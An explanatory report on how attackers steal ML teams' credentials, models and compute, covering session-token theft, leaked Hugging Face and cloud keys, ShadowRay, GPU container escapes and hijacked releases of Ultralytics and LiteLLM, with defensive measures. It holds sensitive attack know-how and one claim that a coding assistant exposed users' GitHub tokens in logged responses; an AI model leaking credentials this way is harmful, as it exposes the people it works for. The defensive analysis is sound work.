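The best count of secrets on real machines comes from data that a worm called Shai-Hulud 2 stole through hijacked npm packages. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, analysed the data in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) and found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines. At least 3,760 of the secrets still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting one file usually leaves other copies, and the owner has to revoke the secret with the service that issued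 it.

GitGuardian also found more than ten secrets on 44% of the machines. That count probably includes repeated copies, because the 405 machines with the most secrets had at least 40,500 between them, more than the 33,185 distinct secrets found. Servers that build and test code automatically made up 59% of the machines. The data show that secrets accumulate wherever developers' code runs, but they don't give a reliable average for a laptop.

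### Why a stolen session gets past the second factor

When Hanna logs in to a website, she enters her password and then a second factor, such as a code from her phone. The site checks both and sends her browser a session token, a long random string that the browser stores as a cookie. The browser then sends the cookie with every request, and the site checks only the cookie, so she doesn't have to log in again each time she clicks a link.

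An ordinary site can't distinguish a cookie sent by the browser that received it from a copy sent by another computer, so a thief can use the copy without the second factor. A stronger second factor, such as a hardware key, makes it much harder to trick Hanna into logging in to a fake site, but the session token from the real site is just as easy to copy. Changing her password may not end the session unless the site also logs out all her devices.

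### CircleCI, December 2022

CircleCI runs build pipelines for other companies. Customers connect their source code to it and store the keys that its machines need to test and release their software. CircleCI (2023) describes in detail how an intruder got from one engineer's laptop to those keys.

Malware infected the laptop on 16 December 2022, and the company's antivirus software missed it. Malwarebytes' *CircleCI* (2023) points out that CircleCI didn't explain how the malware got there, though the files CircleCI told customers to look for included a Mac installer named PTX-Player. The malware stole the session cookie for the engineer's single sign-on, a login that opens many of a company's internal systems. The cookie let the intruder pose as the engineer from another computer.

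The engineer's regular duties included generating access tokens for production, the live systems that serve customers, so the intruder could generate them too. The intruder looked around on 19 December and copied customers' environment variables, keys and tokens on 22 December. CircleCI had encrypted the stored data, but the intruder took the encryption keys from a running program.

A customer noticed suspicious use of a GitHub token and warned CircleCI on 29 December 2022, a week after the theft. CircleCI closed the engineer's access on 4 January 2023 and told all customers to replace every secret they had stored with it. Fewer than five customers had reported intruders in their own systems when the account came out, but CircleCI acknowledged it could not know how many others there were.

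CircleCI had antivirus software, encryption and two-factor login, and the intruder got past all three. The company then required an extra authentication step before anyone could reach production, and expected this to help even if a session was stolen. That seems to be the most useful change, because it would have separated the engineer's everyday login from the power to issue production tokens. CircleCI also refused to blame the engineer, writing that "a security incident is a systems failure".

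North Korean operators stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in a similar way in February 2025. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), they compromised the Mac of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, whose software Bybit used to approve transfers, and hijacked the developer's Amazon cloud sessions to bypass multi-factor authentication. They then altered Safe{Wallet}'s website, which probably misled Bybit's staff into approving the fraudulent transfer.

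### Snowflake's customers, 2024

Snowflake is a cloud service that companies use to store and analyse data. From at least 14 April 2024, a criminal group logged in to Snowflake customers' accounts, downloaded their data and demanded money. Mandiant, the Google-owned security company that investigated, calls the group UNC5537 and estimated that about 165 organisations were affected, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Snowflake learned of the thefts on 23 May and announced them a week later.

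The group didn't have to infect anybody because it could use logins that had already leaked. TechTarget quotes the finding by Mandiant and Snowflake that at least 79.7% of the accounts the group used had "prior credential exposure". Most of the logins came from infostealers on computers that didn't belong to Snowflake, and some dated back to November 2020. Malpedia's *UNC5537* lists six families of infostealer under Mandiant's report, including RedLine and Vidar. A password stolen from a laptop in 2020 could still be used to get into a company's database in 2024 because, in many cases, nobody had changed it and the account didn't require a second factor.

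A second factor would have stopped most of these thefts, unlike the one at CircleCI, because the group mainly had passwords rather than live sessions. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Mandiant wrote that the campaign involved no "particularly novel or sophisticated tool, technique, or procedure".

Mandiant found no sign that anyone had broken into Snowflake's own systems. It was helping Snowflake with the investigation, so its finding wasn't wholly independent, but it traced every case it handled to a customer's stolen login, according to ETDA, a Thai government agency. Responsibility is harder to settle, because the customers left their accounts without a second factor and Snowflake's service allowed them to. Canadian police arrested a suspect on 30 October 2024, and US prosecutors have charged members of the group with extorting $2.5 million from three victims.

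### Secrets that AI organisations exposed themselves

Thieves can also get working keys without an infostealer, because engineers publish them by accident. A researcher may paste a token into a notebook to get an experiment running and later upload the notebook to GitHub.

In November 2025 the cloud security company Wiz published its *Exposure Report* on the private AI companies in the Forbes AI 50, leaving out the few with no presence on GitHub. It found that 65% had leaked at least one secret that Wiz could verify. The researchers searched employees' personal repositories as well as the companies' own. They also searched old versions and deleted copies, because Git keeps earlier versions of a file after someone removes a key from the latest one. One company with a leak had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub. Another company had 60 public repositories and no leak that Wiz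 could find.

In the worst case Wiz describes, a Hugging Face token gave access to about 1,000 private models at an unnamed company. Employees' Weights & Biases keys also exposed the training data for many of the company's private models. The 65% figure counts any company with a working secret, however little that secret gave access to, so it doesn't show how many could have lost their models. Perhaps more worrying, almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies either didn't get through or went unanswered.

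Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, reported 1,681 valid Hugging Face tokens in public code and text on GitHub and Hugging Face. They gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. The tokens of 655 users had write permission, and 77 of those could write to an organisation's account.

Read access would have let a thief copy more than 10,000 private models. Write access may be worse, because an attacker could have replaced a popular checkpoint with a malicious pickle file under its real publisher's name. Lanyado could change the repositories of Meta's Llama 2, EleutherAI's Pythia and BigScience's Bloom, models that people had downloaded millions of times, and he created an empty test model in Meta's account as proof. Many of the organisations revoked their tokens the day he told them. He also found that an older type of organisation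 token, which Hugging Face had officially retired, could still download private models after a small change to the company's software. Hugging Face then fixed this.

More recent figures cover all developers, not just AI companies. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in public GitHub code in 2025, up 81% in a year. Leaks of Weights & Biases keys more than doubled, while leaks of Hugging Face tokens stayed about level. GitGuardian added many detectors for AI services that year, which probably explains part of the overall rise.

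### Microsoft's 38 terabytes

Microsoft's AI researchers exposed far more than a single token in 2020 when they shared some image-recognition models through a download link on GitHub to Azure, Microsoft's cloud storage. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which lets anyone with the link access the storage without logging in. The token's creator chooses which files it opens, what visitors may do with them and when it expires.

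According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, this token opened the whole storage account. Besides the models, the account held 38 terabytes of private files, including backups of two employees' workstations. The backups contained passwords, private keys and over 30,000 internal chat messages, so anyone who followed the link could get much of what an infostealer would have taken from those two machines. The token also let visitors change and delete files. Because the models were in a pickle-based format, an attacker could have added code that would run on the computer of anyone who loaded them.

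The researchers first set the token to expire in October 2021. The day after it expired, someone renewed it until October 2051. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled the token two days later, nearly three years after the researchers had published it. According to Fortune (2023), Microsoft said the mistake had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

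An administrator would have struggled to find this token. Azure keeps no list of SAS tokens of this type, because the user's own computer creates them. To cancel one, an administrator has to replace the account's main key, which also breaks every other link made with it.

### One theft with three kinds of credential

Suppose a malicious package runs on Hanna's laptop for one minute at 10 a.m. on a Monday and then removes itself. It copies the credential that opens her team's bucket of checkpoints. Nobody notices. The result depends on which kind of credential she uses:

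- A permanent access key, which works until someone revokes it.
- A twelve-hour session, which she started at 9 a.m. by logging in with a second factor.
- A session bound to her laptop's hardware. A security chip in the laptop holds a private key that never leaves it. The storage service regularly asks for a fresh signature made with that key, which a copied token can't supply from another computer.

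| Credential | After one hour | After one day | After one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent key | The intruder can read everything in the bucket that Hanna can | The same | The same, including every checkpoint saved since; they may also have sold the key |
| Twelve-hour session | The same as with the permanent key | No access since 9 p.m. on Monday, but they keep whatever they copied | No access, unless they used the session to create another credential |
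| Session bound to the laptop | Normally no access; in some designs a copied token works for a few minutes | No access | No access |

The twelve-hour limit does little against an intruder who acts at once. At one gigabit per second, a 140-gigabyte file of weights takes about 19 minutes to copy, and the eleven hours left on Hanna's session are enough to copy almost five terabytes. The limit works much better against intruders who buy old logins. If Snowflake's customers had used short sessions instead of passwords, a login stolen in 2020 would have expired by the next day.

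The example also assumes that the malware removes itself. If it stays on the laptop, it can steal a new session each time Hanna logs in. The intruders at Safe{Wallet} seem to have done something like this. According to Elastic, the developer's sessions lasted twelve hours, yet the intruders first used one on 5 February 2025 and altered the website about two weeks later. The Hacker News reports that they timed their actions to fit the developer's schedule. They also tried to register their own second-factor device on the developer's account for longer-lasting access, but Amazon's restrictions on temporary sessions stopped them.

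Even when the session is bound to the laptop, malware that is still running there can send requests through the laptop, and the chip will sign them. But the intruder then depends on a machine that Hanna switches off at night and that her employer can monitor and wipe. Of the three, the bound session is the least useful to an intruder, though not every cloud service or command-line tool supports it.

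### Why ML teams keep permanent keys

Permanent keys are common partly because replacing them is risky. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets it had found in public code and confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. GitGuardian attributes this to teams' fear of breaking a live system. If nobody knows which programs use a key, the only way to find out may be to revoke it and see what stops working.

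ML work gives engineers further reasons to use permanent keys. A training run can last for weeks, and a job that relies on a twelve-hour session will lose access to its data or fail to save a checkpoint when the session expires. Teams also rent GPUs from whichever cloud has them available, and each cloud has its own accounts and login system, so engineers copy one storage key to all of them. Outside collaborators often have no company account, and sending them a key or a link takes a minute, while getting them an account may take weeks. Microsoft's researchers needed to share files with the public, and a link that never stopped working was convenient for them and for the people downloading the files.

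A workload identity removes most of these reasons by giving the job an identity of its own, so that it doesn't need a copy of Hanna's key. It usually works like this:

1. An administrator tells the storage service that jobs from a particular project on the company's cluster may read a particular bucket.
2. When a job starts, the cluster gives it a signed statement that says which project it belongs to and expires soon afterwards.
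3. The job's software sends the statement to the storage service, which checks the signature and returns a credential that lasts for perhaps an hour.
4. The software repeats the exchange before each credential expires, for as long as the job runs.

A job can run for a month this way without anyone storing a key that lasts a month. An administrator can set up several clouds to accept statements from the same cluster. The statements often follow the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard, which build pipelines can also use. CircleCI advised customers to switch to OIDC tokens wherever possible so they would no longer need to store long-lived credentials with it. A customer who had already done so for its cloud accounts had no permanent cloud keys at CircleCI for the intruder to take.

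If collaborators' own university or company has a suitable login system, an administrator can give them access through it. Otherwise, Wiz recommends a type of Azure link that lasts at most seven days and is tied to the person who made it. It also recommends keeping the shared files in a storage account that contains nothing else. In Microsoft's case, a separate account would have kept the 38 terabytes out of reach even though the token was valid until 2051.

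Setting up workload identities takes an administrator's time, and a small provider that rents out GPU servers may not support them. A poisoned package inside the job can still request a credential just as the training program does, though the credential opens only what that job needs and soon expires. Hanna's login also still needs protection, because an intruder who has her session could submit a new job that reads the bucket.

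## Shared GPU servers, containers and job schedulers, 2023 to 2026

Few groups can afford to give every engineer their own GPUs, so an intruder who can log in as one engineer, or submit a job in that engineer's name, gets access to machines that colleagues also use. What the intruder can reach next depends on how those machines separate users from one another.

### Two ways to share GPUs

A small research group often buys one server with perhaps eight GPUs and gives everybody an account on it. People log in over SSH, look for a free GPU and start their programs. Linux user accounts, which keep one person's programs out of another's private files, are the only boundary between them. Three conveniences commonly weaken it:

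- Membership of the Docker group. Docker is the best-known program for running containers. In a standard installation, a background service with root rights starts them, and members of a group called "docker" can give that service orders without an administrator's password. They can ask for a container that includes the server's whole disk, so membership amounts to root. Administrators add people to the group because they would otherwise have to start every container themselves.
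- Open scratch folders. Datasets and checkpoints rarely fit in a home directory, so people keep them on a large, fast scratch disk and often let everyone read them. Any account on the server can then copy the checkpoints. If everyone can also write to the folder, an intruder can swap a checkpoint for a malicious pickle file.
- Notebook servers without a login, which are open to every other user of the machine.

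Larger organisations put many GPU servers behind a scheduler, so people request GPUs instead of looking for free ones. Slurm normally still relies on user accounts to keep people's work separate. Kubernetes runs jobs in containers, and its access rules control who may start jobs or read stored secrets in each part of the cluster.

A team may run all its training under one shared service account so that no job depends on a particular employee. Every job then has the same access, so an intruder in one member's job can read the whole team's data and checkpoints. The logs show only the team's account, which makes it harder to work out whose job the intruder used.

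### Why Ray runs anyone's job

Some teams also use Ray, an open-source framework that spreads a Python program over many machines. A researcher sends a job to Ray over the network, through the port that also serves its web dashboard. The job is a command, often with Python files attached. Ray finds machines with enough free processors and runs the command there.

The versions of Ray that attackers later exploited did not check who submitted a job. Anyone who could connect to the dashboard's port could run commands on the cluster without a password. They didn't need to exploit a bug, because the job interface is designed to run commands.

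In late 2023, security researchers reported five flaws in Ray to its developer, Anyscale. According to Oligo Security's *ShadowRay*, Anyscale fixed four in version 2.8.1 but disputed the fifth, the lack of a login, as expected behaviour. The official entry for that flaw, reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022*, includes Anyscale's reply that Ray "is not intended for use outside of a strictly controlled network environment". Anyscale held that whoever sets up a cluster should keep strangers out with a firewall or similar barrier. It accepted that Ray should eventually have a login, but said that adding one was complicated and might break existing programs.

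Oligo, which sells security software, replied that many users did not know they had to build this barrier. Ray's own Kubernetes guide encouraged making the dashboard reachable on every network interface. Industry experts Oligo asked had never heard of the job interface. Many vulnerability scanners gave no warning because they ignore disputed flaws.

Anyscale was right that a scheduler has to run its users' code, but Jupyter does that too and requires a token by default. A trusted network is also weak protection against the intrusions in earlier sections, because a malicious package on Hanna's laptop can reach the dashboard if her laptop can. Ray seems to have added a login since then, because GitLab, a code-hosting company, links to Ray's documentation on token authentication in its advisory on the flaw. Older clusters won't have the login until somebody upgrades them.

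### The ShadowRay campaigns

In March 2024, Oligo reported that it had found hundreds of clusters, each with several machines, compromised in the first campaign, and put the number of compromised servers in the thousands. The earliest sign was a reverse shell opened on 5 September 2023, before researchers had made the flaw public. MITRE's *ShadowRay* lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors affected.

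Most of the clusters were already running cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells when Oligo found them. Oligo valued the computing power at almost a billion dollars, but that figure reflects what such machines cost to rent, not what anyone lost. The secrets on the machines could have done more lasting damage. They included:

- SSH keys, one of which opened every machine in its cluster;
- Hugging Face tokens that could replace existing models;
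- passwords for live databases;
- tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe.

Many clusters also ran with root rights, and on one of them Ray's controller had administrator rights over Kubernetes.

In November 2025, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported a second campaign by different attackers, which may have begun in September 2024. The attackers sent a job to an exposed cluster and then used Ray's scheduler to run their software on every machine in it, so they needed no further flaw or stolen key to spread. They again used the clusters mainly to mine cryptocurrency, and also to look for new clusters to capture. One cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. GitLab removed the attackers' code on 5 November, and they had moved to GitHub by 10 November. When GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened a new account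 within two hours.

By then more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and the Oligo researchers had confirmed only a portion of the rest as vulnerable or compromised. It is unclear how much the number had grown. Lumelsky and Elbaz compare the total with "the few thousand" of their first investigation but also describe a tenfold increase, which would mean a starting point of more than 20,000.

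The attackers took database passwords from some clusters. One server was connected to a network folder holding a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets, the product of several years' work. The attackers could have read the archive, but the researchers do not show that they copied it. Most of these intruders seem to have wanted the GPUs themselves, but nothing on the machines would have stopped them from taking the models.

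### Escaping from a GPU container

Containers separate users much better than accounts do, but a container normally has no access to the GPU. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit adds this access by attaching the GPU driver's files to the container as it starts. The toolkit does this as root on the host machine, so a program with full control of the host briefly handles files chosen by whoever made the container's image, the package from which the container starts.

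In September 2024 Wiz reported a flaw in this step. The toolkit checked a file's location a moment before using the file. A malicious image could change the location in between, causing the toolkit to attach the host's whole disk to the container. At first the intruder could only read the disk, but they could also send commands to Docker's background service and get root that way, much as a member of the Docker group can.

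Running a malicious container image on a workstation gave the image's maker control of the machine. On a shared cluster, it gave them the data and secrets of other jobs on the same server, and sometimes of the whole cluster. Wiz estimated that over 35% of cloud environments were affected. It also found that the attack worked at several cloud providers, and that at some of them an attacker could have taken over an entire Kubernetes cluster shared by different customers. The server did not have to be reachable from the internet, because the attack only required someone to run the image.

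NVIDIA released a patch on 26 September 2024, but its security team then found that the patch did not fully solve the problem. Wiz withheld the technical details until a second fix was ready. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a separate flaw from 2025, in which a helper program with root rights on the host accepted settings from the container's image. A malicious image could use those settings to make the helper run the image's code. Another timing error came to light in 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* warns that an attacker could use it to run code and gain extra rights, and Red Hat's *Bug 2496027 (CVE-2026-24260)* (2026) dates the report to 1 July.

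| Flaw | What went wrong | Toolkit versions affected | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | A file could change between check and use | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2, but not completely |
| CVE-2025-23359 | Attackers could get around the first patch | Before 1.17.4 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | A root-level helper accepted settings from the image | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Again a gap between check and use | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

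The first flaw, from 2024, was in a step that attached graphics libraries from the container image for compatibility with other driver versions. Wiz advises administrators to leave the setting that skips these libraries turned on. Teams that attached GPUs through the Container Device Interface, a newer method, were not exposed to this flaw. On toolkit versions before 1.17.5, however, they were the only ones exposed to the 2025 flaw. gVisor, Google's stricter system for isolating containers, did not block the 2024 attack, though the last step, gaining root access, needed changes on some versions of Linux.

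Wiz concludes that a container should not be the only barrier between people who don't trust each other, and recommends adding at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. Four flaws in two years in the same small piece of software support that conclusion. Wiz describes demonstrations, not attacks by criminals, so the flaws may have caused no practical damage.

Hanna can still run a paper's code in a throwaway container. The attacks that Wiz demonstrated happen while a container starts and depend on a malicious image, so she is much safer starting from a trusted publisher's image and copying the code into it than running an image built by a stranger.

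### Data left in GPU memory

Programs on a shared GPU can also leave data behind in local memory, a small, fast working area. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that some GPUs do not clear this memory between programs, so the next program can read what is left, even if it runs under a different user account or in a different container. On an AMD graphics card, the researchers recovered about 181 megabytes for each question put to a small language model, enough to reconstruct its answer closely. They could identify which public model was running but could not collect all its weights, so the technique is better suited to spying on conversations than to stealing models.

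They found the problem on GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD, and Google confirmed it on some from Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm said their products were not affected, and a test on an Intel GPU did not show the problem. Most AI training runs on NVIDIA hardware, though earlier academic work had found similar leaks there.

AMD's data-centre GPUs were affected too, including the MI300X, which companies buy for AI. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes an operating mode that clears some of the GPU's memory between programs and prevents them from running at the same time. Administrators have to turn it on. AMD expects the mode to slow down a GPU shared by several programs, by an amount that depends on how many there are, but gives no figures. A GPU that runs one program at a time should slow down much less.

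### The ByteDance intern

A disgruntled employee already has a company account and access to colleagues' work, so they don't need to break in. In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had sabotaged training on more than 8,000 GPUs and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars.

On 19 October, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project, Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. The intern worked for the team that develops the company's advertising technology. ByteDance said its commercial projects, online services and large language models were unaffected, and called the claims about GPUs and losses exaggerated. It did not give its own figure for the damage.

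The company then sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. It alleges that he tampered with the project in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). Insurance Journal (2024) described the target as the training infrastructure for a large language model, which is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's earlier statement.

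Neither that statement nor the reported claims in the lawsuit explain how he did it. The most specific account comes from the Chinese news outlet Jiemian, which reported that he exploited a vulnerability in Hugging Face to insert destructive code into models the company shared internally, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024). Lv's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* treats a similar story as an online rumour.

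Jiemian's account is equally consistent with a malicious pickle checkpoint, custom Python code stored beside a model, and a flaw in one of Hugging Face's libraries. Checkpoint loading is a plausible route, but nobody has established that he used it.

An unnamed industry insider told Lv that the breach showed a lack of "permission isolation", meaning limits on which parts of a project each person can change. If the breach came through a shared checkpoint, two ordinary measures would probably have blocked it: allowing only the job that produced the checkpoint to overwrite it, and having colleagues load it in PyTorch's weights-only mode.

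### What each kind of separation costs

Administrators can separate users more strictly than by giving them separate accounts, but this usually leaves more GPUs idle. In the table, a node is one server in a cluster. When a job gets a whole node, no other user's jobs run on that server until it finishes.

| Separation | What users still share | What an intruder needs to cross it | Cost in GPU use |
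|---|---|---|---|
| User account | The operating system, scratch disks and sometimes a GPU | One careless permission, or a flaw that gives root | None, since anyone can take a free GPU |
| Container | The kernel, and the root-level programs that start containers | A flaw in either, or a setting that exposes the host's files | Almost none |
| Virtual machine | The hardware, and the software that divides it up | A flaw in that software, which is usually harder to find | A small slowdown; GPUs assigned to an idle virtual machine stay reserved |
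| Whole node | The network and central storage | A stolen credential, or an open service elsewhere on the network | Every GPU on the node that the job doesn't use |

Suppose Hanna needs one GPU for ten hours and the cluster's nodes have eight GPUs each. If she runs her job in a container on a shared node, she takes up 10 GPU-hours and others can use the remaining seven GPUs. If she has the whole node to herself, she takes up 80 GPU-hours and leaves 70 unused. Lumelsky and Elbaz give the cloud price of an A100, a common NVIDIA GPU for AI, as $3 to $4 an hour, so not sharing the node costs an extra $210 to $280. If her job used all eight GPUs, having the node to herself would cost nothing extra.

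Large training runs already fill whole nodes, so a company can separate its most valuable jobs from everyone else's at almost no extra cost. It is more expensive to give a whole node to each notebook or quick test, and these jobs are the most likely to include a stranger's code. A sensible compromise is to set aside a few nodes for them, perhaps with older GPUs and without access to the company's checkpoints. Users who trust one another can share one of these nodes by running their jobs in containers.

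The stronger options also have gaps. When two virtual machines share a GPU, one may be able to read data the other left on it, and AMD lists separate fixes for this on some products. A node assigned to one user at a time still needs cleaning between users, or the next user may find the previous one's files on its scratch disk.

None of the four protects files that every job can open over the network. The 240-gigabyte archive in the second ShadowRay campaign was in a network folder, and the models in Jiemian's account of the ByteDance case were shared on purpose. An intruder could have reached either one even from a node that no one else was using. Central storage therefore needs separate permissions for each project, however the company divides up its GPUs.

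## Hijacked releases of genuine AI packages, 2024 to 2026

In a hijacked release, an attacker gets into a genuine project's account or build pipeline and publishes a malicious version of the real package. Unlike the deepseeek upload, this doesn't require anyone to type or copy the wrong name. Hanna can check the spelling, the publisher and the link to the source code and find nothing wrong. If her requirements file accepts any new version, pip will install the malicious one without her choosing it.

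### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics makes the YOLO image-recognition models and publishes a Python package for using them. On 4 December 2024, version 8.3.41 of the package appeared on PyPI with a hidden cryptocurrency miner, although the project's source code on GitHub was clean.

The attacker had come in through the build pipeline. Ultralytics used GitHub Actions, a service that runs build and test jobs when something changes in a repository. Anyone could propose a code change, and one of the project's jobs processed these proposals with more permissions than it needed. The attacker hid commands in a proposal's branch name, and the job ran them. The commands altered the build cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse to save time. When the release job next ran, it took the altered files from the cache and packed the miner into the new version, without any maintainer having approved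 malicious code.

Ultralytics published 8.3.42 as a replacement, but that version came from the same pipeline and also contained the miner. Two days later the attacker released two more malicious versions using an old PyPI token that the project no longer needed but had not revoked.

Mining takes a lot of processor time, so users soon noticed it. The same access would have let the attacker steal keys much more quietly.

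### From a security scanner to LiteLLM, March 2026

Programs use LiteLLM to send requests to many companies' language models through one interface. Organisations often run it as a proxy, a central server that holds their keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. A thief who gets into one proxy may get all of those keys. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) puts LiteLLM's downloads at three million a day.

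The March attack began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. On 1 March its maker, Aqua Security, had disclosed an earlier intrusion, and it then replaced its credentials over several days. On 19 March the criminal group TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a malicious Trivy release. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the group also moved 75 of the 76 tags of trivy-action, which runs Trivy inside GitHub Actions. A tag is a label that points to one state of the code, and anyone with enough rights can move it. Projects set to use an old version of trivy-action therefore got the malware.

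LiteLLM's build pipeline installed Trivy automatically. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) explains that the compromised scanner could read the pipeline's environment, and that the attackers took the project's PyPI publishing tokens from it. On 24 March they uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later, according to a timeline from Future AGI, a software vendor. They uploaded both directly to PyPI, so the code on GitHub was again clean.

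TeamPCP had also hijacked tools from Checkmarx, another security company, the day before. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* quotes a researcher at Endor Labs who thought the group chose security tools deliberately, because such tools run in places likely to contain valuable credentials.

#### The startup file

The two LiteLLM versions ran their malware at different moments. In 1.82.7, it ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy module, according to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Version 1.82.8 added a `.pth` file that ran the malware every time Python started. Python reads the `.pth` files in its package folder at startup. These files normally list where to find more packages, but Python runs any line in them that begins with `import` as code.

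After installing LiteLLM 1.82.8, Hanna would have started the malware by running any Python program in that environment, including pip, even if she never used the package. Refusing source packages would not have protected her.

The malware collected environment variables, SSH keys, Git and cloud credentials, Kubernetes settings and cryptocurrency wallets. Sonatype found that it sometimes used the credentials immediately, for example to query Amazon's cloud. It also installed a background program that checked the attackers' server for more code every 50 minutes, so removing LiteLLM did not clean the machine.

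ITPro reports that if the malware gained access to a Kubernetes cluster, it tried to start a privileged pod on every server. A pod is one or more containers that Kubernetes runs as a unit, and a privileged pod has almost as much power over its server as root. One engineer's installation could therefore expose colleagues' jobs across the whole cluster if the credentials on her machine allowed the malware to create such pods. Administrators can prevent this step by forbidding ordinary users to create privileged pods.

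#### A crash gives it away

Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the attack because his Mac stopped responding. He had started a helper program for his code editor, which downloaded the newest version of LiteLLM minutes after its release, according to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information*. The startup file launched a second Python process to run the malware. That process read the same startup file and launched another, and this repeated until the machine ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* calls this an unintended side effect. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that without the mistake the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer.

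LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that PyPI quarantined the hijacked versions after about 40 minutes, while Sonatype says it took at least two hours. LiteLLM warned that anyone who had installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC that day might be affected. InfoQ reports more than 40,000 downloads. People who used LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because it specified exact versions of its dependencies.

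The stolen data resurfaced in August, when the security company Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 files. It traced 118,829 of them, all copied from machines that build and test software, to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco. Another company, CloudSEK, also counted nearly 2,500 organisations but stressed that this measured exposure, not confirmed intrusions. Many other files contained passwords and keys that looked valid but nothing to identify their owners, so some victims may not know they need to replace anything.

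### The second LiteLLM hijack, October 2026

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. It signed its Docker images and allowed only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, to publish releases, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade report. But on 21 October the new pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026).

On the day, the company said that the attacker had used stolen GitHub tokens belonging to three engineers. It suspected that the tokens had leaked through log files, because the coding assistant Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub token in responses that LiteLLM recorded. Two days later it published a fuller analysis and warned that parts of its early updates had been inaccurate or incomplete. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the analysis, which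 traces the theft to a different mistake:

1. On 27 May someone put a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to a deployment of LiteLLM's experimental Agent Platform. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
2. On 10 October the attacker used that key to enter the platform and extract a GitHub token. The platform needed the token to propose code changes, but it belonged to the organisation's owner and opened every repository.
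3. The attacker then ran jobs in the build pipeline that collected similar tokens from two engineers.
4. On 21 October the attacker altered the pipeline and started the release from one engineer's account, approved it from another's, and erased the job records from the third, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

The rule about the office laptop might have stopped the last step, but LiteLLM had relaxed it that week so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release, because it wanted to send customers bug fixes every day. A second approver protects against one careless or dishonest engineer, but not against someone who holds both engineers' tokens. If approval had required a touch on a hardware key, the second token would not have been enough.

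The altered pipeline took its code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, one hyphen away from the real BerriAI/litellm. Lookalike names still work, but this one had to fool the pipeline's reviewers rather than the people installing the package.

Version 1.107.0 also used startup files. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) lists cloud tokens, private keys, browser data and the login files of AI coding tools among the malware's targets. The malware also tried to copy the provider keys stored in LiteLLM proxies. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. LiteLLM advised victims to delete the malicious files before running pip, because running pip would trigger the malware again.

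The malicious LiteLLM release, 1.107.0, was on PyPI for less than two hours and had about 49,000 downloads. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 23 million downloads a week, PyPI would have delivered some 230,000 copies in that time. Perhaps four-fifths of those were older versions, which suggests that pinning protected many users who had never heard of the attack. Users of the Docker image, who had been safe in March, were exposed this time because the attacker controlled the pipeline that built the image. The image tagged `latest` was malicious for about two and a half hours.

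### Worms that spread through publishers

TeamPCP chose its route to LiteLLM, but malware can also find the next package by itself. The best-known example is Shai-Hulud, a worm that first spread through npm in September 2025. It works as a loop:

1. A developer installs an infected package.
2. The worm steals the developer's secrets, including any token for publishing packages.
3. It looks up which packages that token can publish, adds itself to them and releases new versions.
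4. Other developers install those versions, and the loop starts again.

Most people who install a package cannot publish one, so the worm steals from them without spreading further. It keeps spreading as long as each infected publisher leads, on average, to at least one more. An ML engineer who once released a small library alongside a paper may still have the publishing token on her laptop, and the worm could use it to infect the library's users.

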